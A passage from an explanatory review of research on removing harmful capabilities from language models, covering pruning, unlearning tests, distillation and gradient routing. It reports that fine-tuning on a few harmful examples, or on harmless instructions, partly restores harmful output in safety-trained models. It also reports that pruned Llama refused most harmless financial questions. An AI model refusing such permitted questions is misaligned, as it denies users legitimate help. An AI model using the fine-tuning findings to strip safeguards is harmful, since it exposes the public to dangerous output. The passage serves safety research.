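Orgad and colleagues then fine-tuned the pruned models on a small number of harmful examples, and harmful generation partly returned. The examples were far too few to teach the facts needed for unrelated requests, so the models must have kept at least some of those facts. This is better evidence that knowledge survived pruning than the explanations are.

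The recovered answers were often less useful than their StrongREJECT scores implied. Some were laid out like detailed answers but contained only vague or absurd content. Others changed the subject or stopped before reaching anything practical. The researchers therefore had another language model rate, from 1 to 10, how much each answer would help someone with bad intentions. The median was 9 for each of the three unpruned models after the same fine-tuning. The pruned models gave many more answers rated 4 or lower.

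These empty answers have two plausible explanations. Pruning may have damaged the model's access to the details, or the brief fine-tuning may have restored the style of a harmful answer before its content. Measuring the answers' usefulness as training continued would help to distinguish these explanations, because a quick rise would mean the details were still easy to recover.

Harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusal, so the researchers trained each model on ordinary public instructions and tested it on harmful requests without a jailbreak. The scores before this training come from their translation experiment, which included the same kind of requests in plain English as a control.

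| Model | Unpruned, before | Unpruned, after | Pruned, before | Pruned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.026 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.088 | 0.204 | 0.011 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.095 | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.153 |

The pruned models ended with lower scores in every case, by 88% in Llama, 59% in the smaller Qwen and 32% in the larger one. Orgad and colleagues describe the increase as significantly smaller in the pruned models. This is clearly true of Llama, but the larger Qwen's score rose by 0.140 with pruning and 0.129 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Pruning lowered this model's starting score but did not visibly protect it against the training. This model also kept the most harmful ability when the researchers switched off refusal, so much of its apparent improvement may have come from refusal that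 the harmless training then weakened.

### Harmless questions near refused topics

Models learn to refuse some requests for financial advice, such as help with insider trading, but most questions about money are harmless. Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless financial questions to test whether pruning changed how models respond to them. After pruning, Llama's refusal rate on these questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%, and the share it answered at length fell from 86.4% to 12.1%.

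After pruning, the Qwen models often apologised and then answered. The smaller one apologised in 73.0% of its replies and the larger one in 45.9%, although neither had done so before. Their refusal rates stayed below 1.5%, and about nine in ten replies were still long answers. The pruned models' replies were also slightly less coherent.

Standard benchmarks miss this because few of their questions come close to a topic that models learn to refuse. If one question in a hundred concerned personal finance, even Llama's large rise in refusals would lower the overall score by less than 0.7 percentage points. Many of these benchmarks also compare the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed list of answers, so the model has no chance to refuse. Models can refuse open-ended instructions, and the pruned models' scores fell most on instruction following.

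The pruning method also draws on few examples of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. It protects weights that matter for ordinary instructions, but the researchers had removed safety-related prompts from those instructions. Adding more harmless requests about sensitive subjects might reduce the side effects, but it might also protect weights that harmful answers need, making pruning less effective. The published results don't show how large that trade-off is, or whether subjects such as medicine and computer security are affected as much as finance.

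### Testing whether unlearning removes knowledge

Machine unlearning aims at the knowledge itself. It usually means training a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject and to stay the same elsewhere. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define success strictly. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question, θ the original weights and *U* the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if

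$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the year in which the World Health Organization was founded. If the true answer were 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from chance.

Nobody can calculate whether unlearning has removed facts from a real model or only hidden them, so researchers test this indirectly. They choose facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining can't teach the remaining facts, so if the model now answers questions about them correctly, the unlearning had only hidden them.

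Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pre-training, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This slightly overstates recovery, because a model can guess a quarter of the answers to four-option questions. If the original scored 80%, for example, 88% of that would be about 70%, which is 83% of the original's advantage over guessing, so most of the information had still survived. Retraining recovered the hidden facts even when they made one method so aggressive that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%.

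Invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning were easier to remove. After two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so the models unlearned with those two methods can have kept little real knowledge of them. The result comes from only one dataset, but it suggests that tests on recently taught material make unlearning look more reliable than it is for material from pre-training.

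The test can show that information survives but not that it is gone. A model might hide each fact separately, so retraining on some facts would not reveal the others. But when Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some people's birthdays and not others', retraining still raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't easily measure a skill such as programming or the general ability to write harmful answers.

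Newer methods have not solved the problem. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) used harmless abilities, such as knowledge of geography and film directors or programming in Perl, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. No method they tested could at once remove only the chosen ability, leave nearby skills intact and resist further training. Four methods that try to locate the ability in particular weights or features either did no better than untargeted changes or gave inconclusive results.

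Some of their models could no longer produce a fact but still recognised it. One experiment used representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which disrupts a model's internal activations on the chosen subject. In the runs that edited the deepest layer, the models ranked the correct completion first only 47% to 60% of the time. When asked yes or no about each candidate, the same models favoured the correct one for every fact tested. Orgad and colleagues found a similar gap between producing and recognising. In both cases, testing only the model's answers would have missed what remained.

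The Perl experiments show why a good stopping point is hard to find. Editing every layer at once cut the share of problems solved from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps. Editing a single layer gave a smoother decline and spared other programming languages, but all five resulting models recovered at least half of the lost performance after training on eight examples.

Proud and Fram found that rounding a retrained model to bfloat16, the usual format for released weights, erased 82% of the recovery from their gentlest retraining but almost none of the effect of stronger retraining. A test that used only gentle retraining and the rounded weights could therefore make unlearning look durable when it isn't.

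### Distillation after unlearning

In distillation, one model learns to imitate another's output probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that the imitator's starting weights affect how quickly it learns afterwards. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster.

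A student that started from random weights and learned to match the same probabilities relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two students gave nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must come from what the bilingual model's weights had kept. Once that model's outputs matched, the loss was close to zero, so further training would have done little to remove what remained. Safety training based only on a model's answers has the same limitation.

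This suggests a practical method, which is to apply ordinary unlearning and then distil the result into a new model. The new model copies the behaviour but never receives the hidden ability. Training it from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

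Here *N* is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the unlearned model to erase. At α = 0 the student starts as a copy of the unlearned model, and at α = β = 1 it starts from random weights. Larger values of α slowed relearning but required more distillation to repair the model's other abilities.

At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only about 0.01% of the pre-training data. These figures are from small models and simple language and arithmetic tasks. On Gemma-2-2B and weapons-related questions, the method also slowed relearning, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were 4.88% lower, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to too little distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original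 training.

Pruning resembles ordinary unlearning in this respect, because it left more than 99.99% of the weights unchanged in Orgad and colleagues' experiments. Distilling one of their pruned models into new weights would show whether distillation makes harmful generation harder to restore.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Gradient routing avoids having to find the relevant weights afterwards by deciding during training where the model will store certain knowledge. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with a mask *m* that depends on the training text. For a layer's activations *a*, they compute

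$$a' = m \odot a + (1-m)\odot \text{stop}(a)$$

The stop function leaves a value unchanged but blocks the gradient that would flow back through it. The two parts add up to *a*, so the model's output is the same as usual. But where *m* is 0, the text does not change the weights behind that activation. A developer can direct the updates from text on a dangerous subject to a few chosen neurons, then delete those neurons when training ends.

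In a small model trained on children's stories, the researchers routed stories about forests to a chosen region and then deleted that region. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed the subject more thoroughly than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data. The likely reason is an effect they call absorption. Once the chosen region has learned something useful about forests, it also helps to predict the unlabelled stories, so the rest of the model has less to learn from them. However, the model performed worse on other stories, and the drop grew with the amount of text they routed.

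They also trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 tokens related to virology. Deleting the region at first damaged ordinary text as much as virology, but a short round of ordinary training repaired most of the damage. After they then retrained the model on two virology examples, its loss on virology text was still 0.182 higher than before deletion, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. The model therefore gave the correct virology tokens about 17% less probability on average, so the effect was selective but the removal was far from complete.

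Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, work done for the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Text labelled as dangerous changes only the reserved weights. For some of the text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are set to zero to prepare the model for their removal. Unlabelled text trains the model normally. The team tested this on a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology.

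After deletion, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to regain the biology performance of an ordinary model, while a model that had undergone RMU needed only 50. A model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 350 steps, and one trained on less strictly filtered data needed 325. The deletion method required about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance. In a separate experiment with two languages, the remaining weights learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled tokens of the unwanted language as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, less than 1% of that number.

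These models are tiny by current standards. Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predict text about biology, not whether they can carry out a dangerous task. Deletion also can't stop someone from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights. They added a small module for each sensitive subject, which a developer can switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else. With the virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics module off, the model resisted retraining about as well as one trained on filtered data, and much better than one that had undergone unlearning. The retraining used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect that more would partly restore the missing knowledge.

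One training run can provide every combination of subjects, so five versions of a model took a fifth of the computation of training five filtered ones. General ability fell slightly. In a test on simple stories, the shared part of the model performed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 94% of its training, compared with 96% for filtering. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any of its production models.

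These methods require a developer to choose the subjects before pre-training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move knowledge within an existing model. The method applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of many parallel MLPs, called experts. It freezes the parts that all tokens share and trains new experts on the dangerous text. It also trains the original experts on ordinary text with the new ones switched off. The dangerous knowledge in the original experts should then fade, and the developer can remove the new experts.

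Gradient routing may also work for behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a simple grid world to reach two kinds of square, one wanted and one unwanted, and routed what it learned about each to a separate module. With only the module for the wanted squares, the agent behaved as intended even when the researchers had labelled few of the outcomes. A language model's tendency to comply would be harder to confine, because the model can learn it from almost any text, so a developer would have no clear set of texts to route.
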